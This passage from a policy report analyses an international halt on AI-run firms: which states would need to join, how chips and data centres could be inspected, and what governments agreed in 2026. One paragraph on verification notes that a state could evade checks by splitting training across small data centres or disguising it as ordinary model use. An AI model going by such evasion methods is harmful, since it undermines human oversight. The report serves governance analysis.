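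| States that halt | Share of AI-run activity left | Time to regain the old total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the United States | 77% | 0.6 years |
| The United States alone | 23% | 3.6 years |
| Everyone except China | 12% | 5.2 years |
| The United States and China | 11% | 5.4 years |

The growth rate would be much harder to hold down if only China stayed out than if the United States and China both joined, even though these last two groups look almost equal. In the first case, the remaining activity would be in a country with its own chip factories, a huge steel industry and nuclear weapons. In the second, it would be scattered over dozens of countries, most of which import all their advanced chips.

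A minimal group would be the United States and China, together with four countries that supply the chip industry: Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. If those six joined, other countries would have only the chips they already owned. Britain, France, India and the Gulf states would not be essential at first, but they could become so if they had bought enough chips before the halt.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and China does not recognise its government. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear controls as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it lets in international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

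The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea built them after leaving. The treaty is still useful, because nine nuclear powers are less dangerous than thirty. But a halt with the same record would have failed if one large AI-run economy were enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Checking that AI-run firms had stopped

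Each government would want proof that the others were keeping their promise. Much of the work of verifying limits on large-scale AI is counting chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several overlapping checks, so that a government trying to cheat would have to get past all of them. Inspectors could search for undeclared clusters and check data centre suppliers' records against the list of declared sites. Cameras could show whether anyone had removed or tampered with chips. Inspectors could also examine a building's design for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

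It is easier to locate chips than to determine what they are being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state could split a large training run among several small data centres, or disguise it as ordinary use of existing models. One possible remedy is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model requires very fast connections, while running one usually requires less speed, so slow connections would prevent training but still allow existing models to run.

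Letting data centres run models but not train them would not enforce a halt, because an AI-run firm only needs to run them. A model that drafts a purchase order for a human manager does the same calculations as one that places the order itself. To find out whether a human can overrule the model, inspectors would have to interview the company's staff and check who approved its decisions. They could have far more places to check than nuclear inspectors do. The IAEA monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear sites, while Delaware alone has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses.

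Governments could avoid the problem by limiting the total number of chips that may run, whatever their purpose. Inspectors could check this by counting chips and measuring electricity use. But such a limit would also take AI away from hospitals and human-run companies, and AI-run firms that earned more per chip might outbid them for the remaining chips. A halt that covered only large firms would be incomplete but might be more practical, because two governments could check it and a few thousand steelmakers, banks and manufacturers matter more than millions of shops.

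### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The incident channel obliges the two countries to talk when something goes wrong, but not to stop anything.

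Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump argued that rules might hold back innovation, while Xi wanted people to stay in charge of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

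The military commitment resembles a halt more than a pause does, because it limits what AI may decide rather than how capable it may become. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", which suggests that the two governments can accept such a limit while still competing. But he described it in a television interview, mentioned no inspections, and also spoke more narrowly of "major" military operations. Keeping a human in the chain of command is much easier for an army than replacing the management of a steel industry. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

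Dario Amodei's proposals would bind companies, and only if governments adopted them. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined an American law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI could be used to build better AI. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

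*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily, but that others have received it coldly. The plan would not affect an AI-run firm that used a finished model. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

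On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents and ways to shut systems down. They set no deadlines or common limits, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The promised shutdown mechanisms could help in a halt, since they would let developers stop the models that AI-run firms rent. But the minimal group's two most important members, the United States and China, did not sign.

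Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, or by November 2027, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A secretary-general can propose a framework but cannot make any state accept it, and Trump had rejected global regulation four days earlier.

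### Sceptical and hopeful readings

*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, gives reasons for both doubt and hope about the September proposals. Anton Leicht points out that companies have not agreed on what "pacing" means, that Trump is not interested and that Congress is unlikely to act in time. He also argues that if one major developer refuses to slow down, "we still face almost as much risk". Scott Singer adds that the science of verification is at an early stage and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

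Singer is more hopeful about China. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering, but Singer thinks this position probably reflects the rivalry with the United States and could change as Chinese companies find more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, is doubtful about the two presidents in its 2026 commentary *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*, but it also warns against ruling them out.

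The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Neither government would have to give anything up at this stage, and the verification tools would be ready if both became frightened. But the tools would be designed to check AI research, and someone would still have to work out how to check who runs a company.

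If Singer is right, American chip controls might delay China's change of mind. Chinese companies would develop the alarming models later, so their government might go on doubting the danger for months after Washington had stopped. American companies could shorten that delay by using the new incident channel to show China what had gone wrong with their own models, though Chinese officials would have to believe the evidence.
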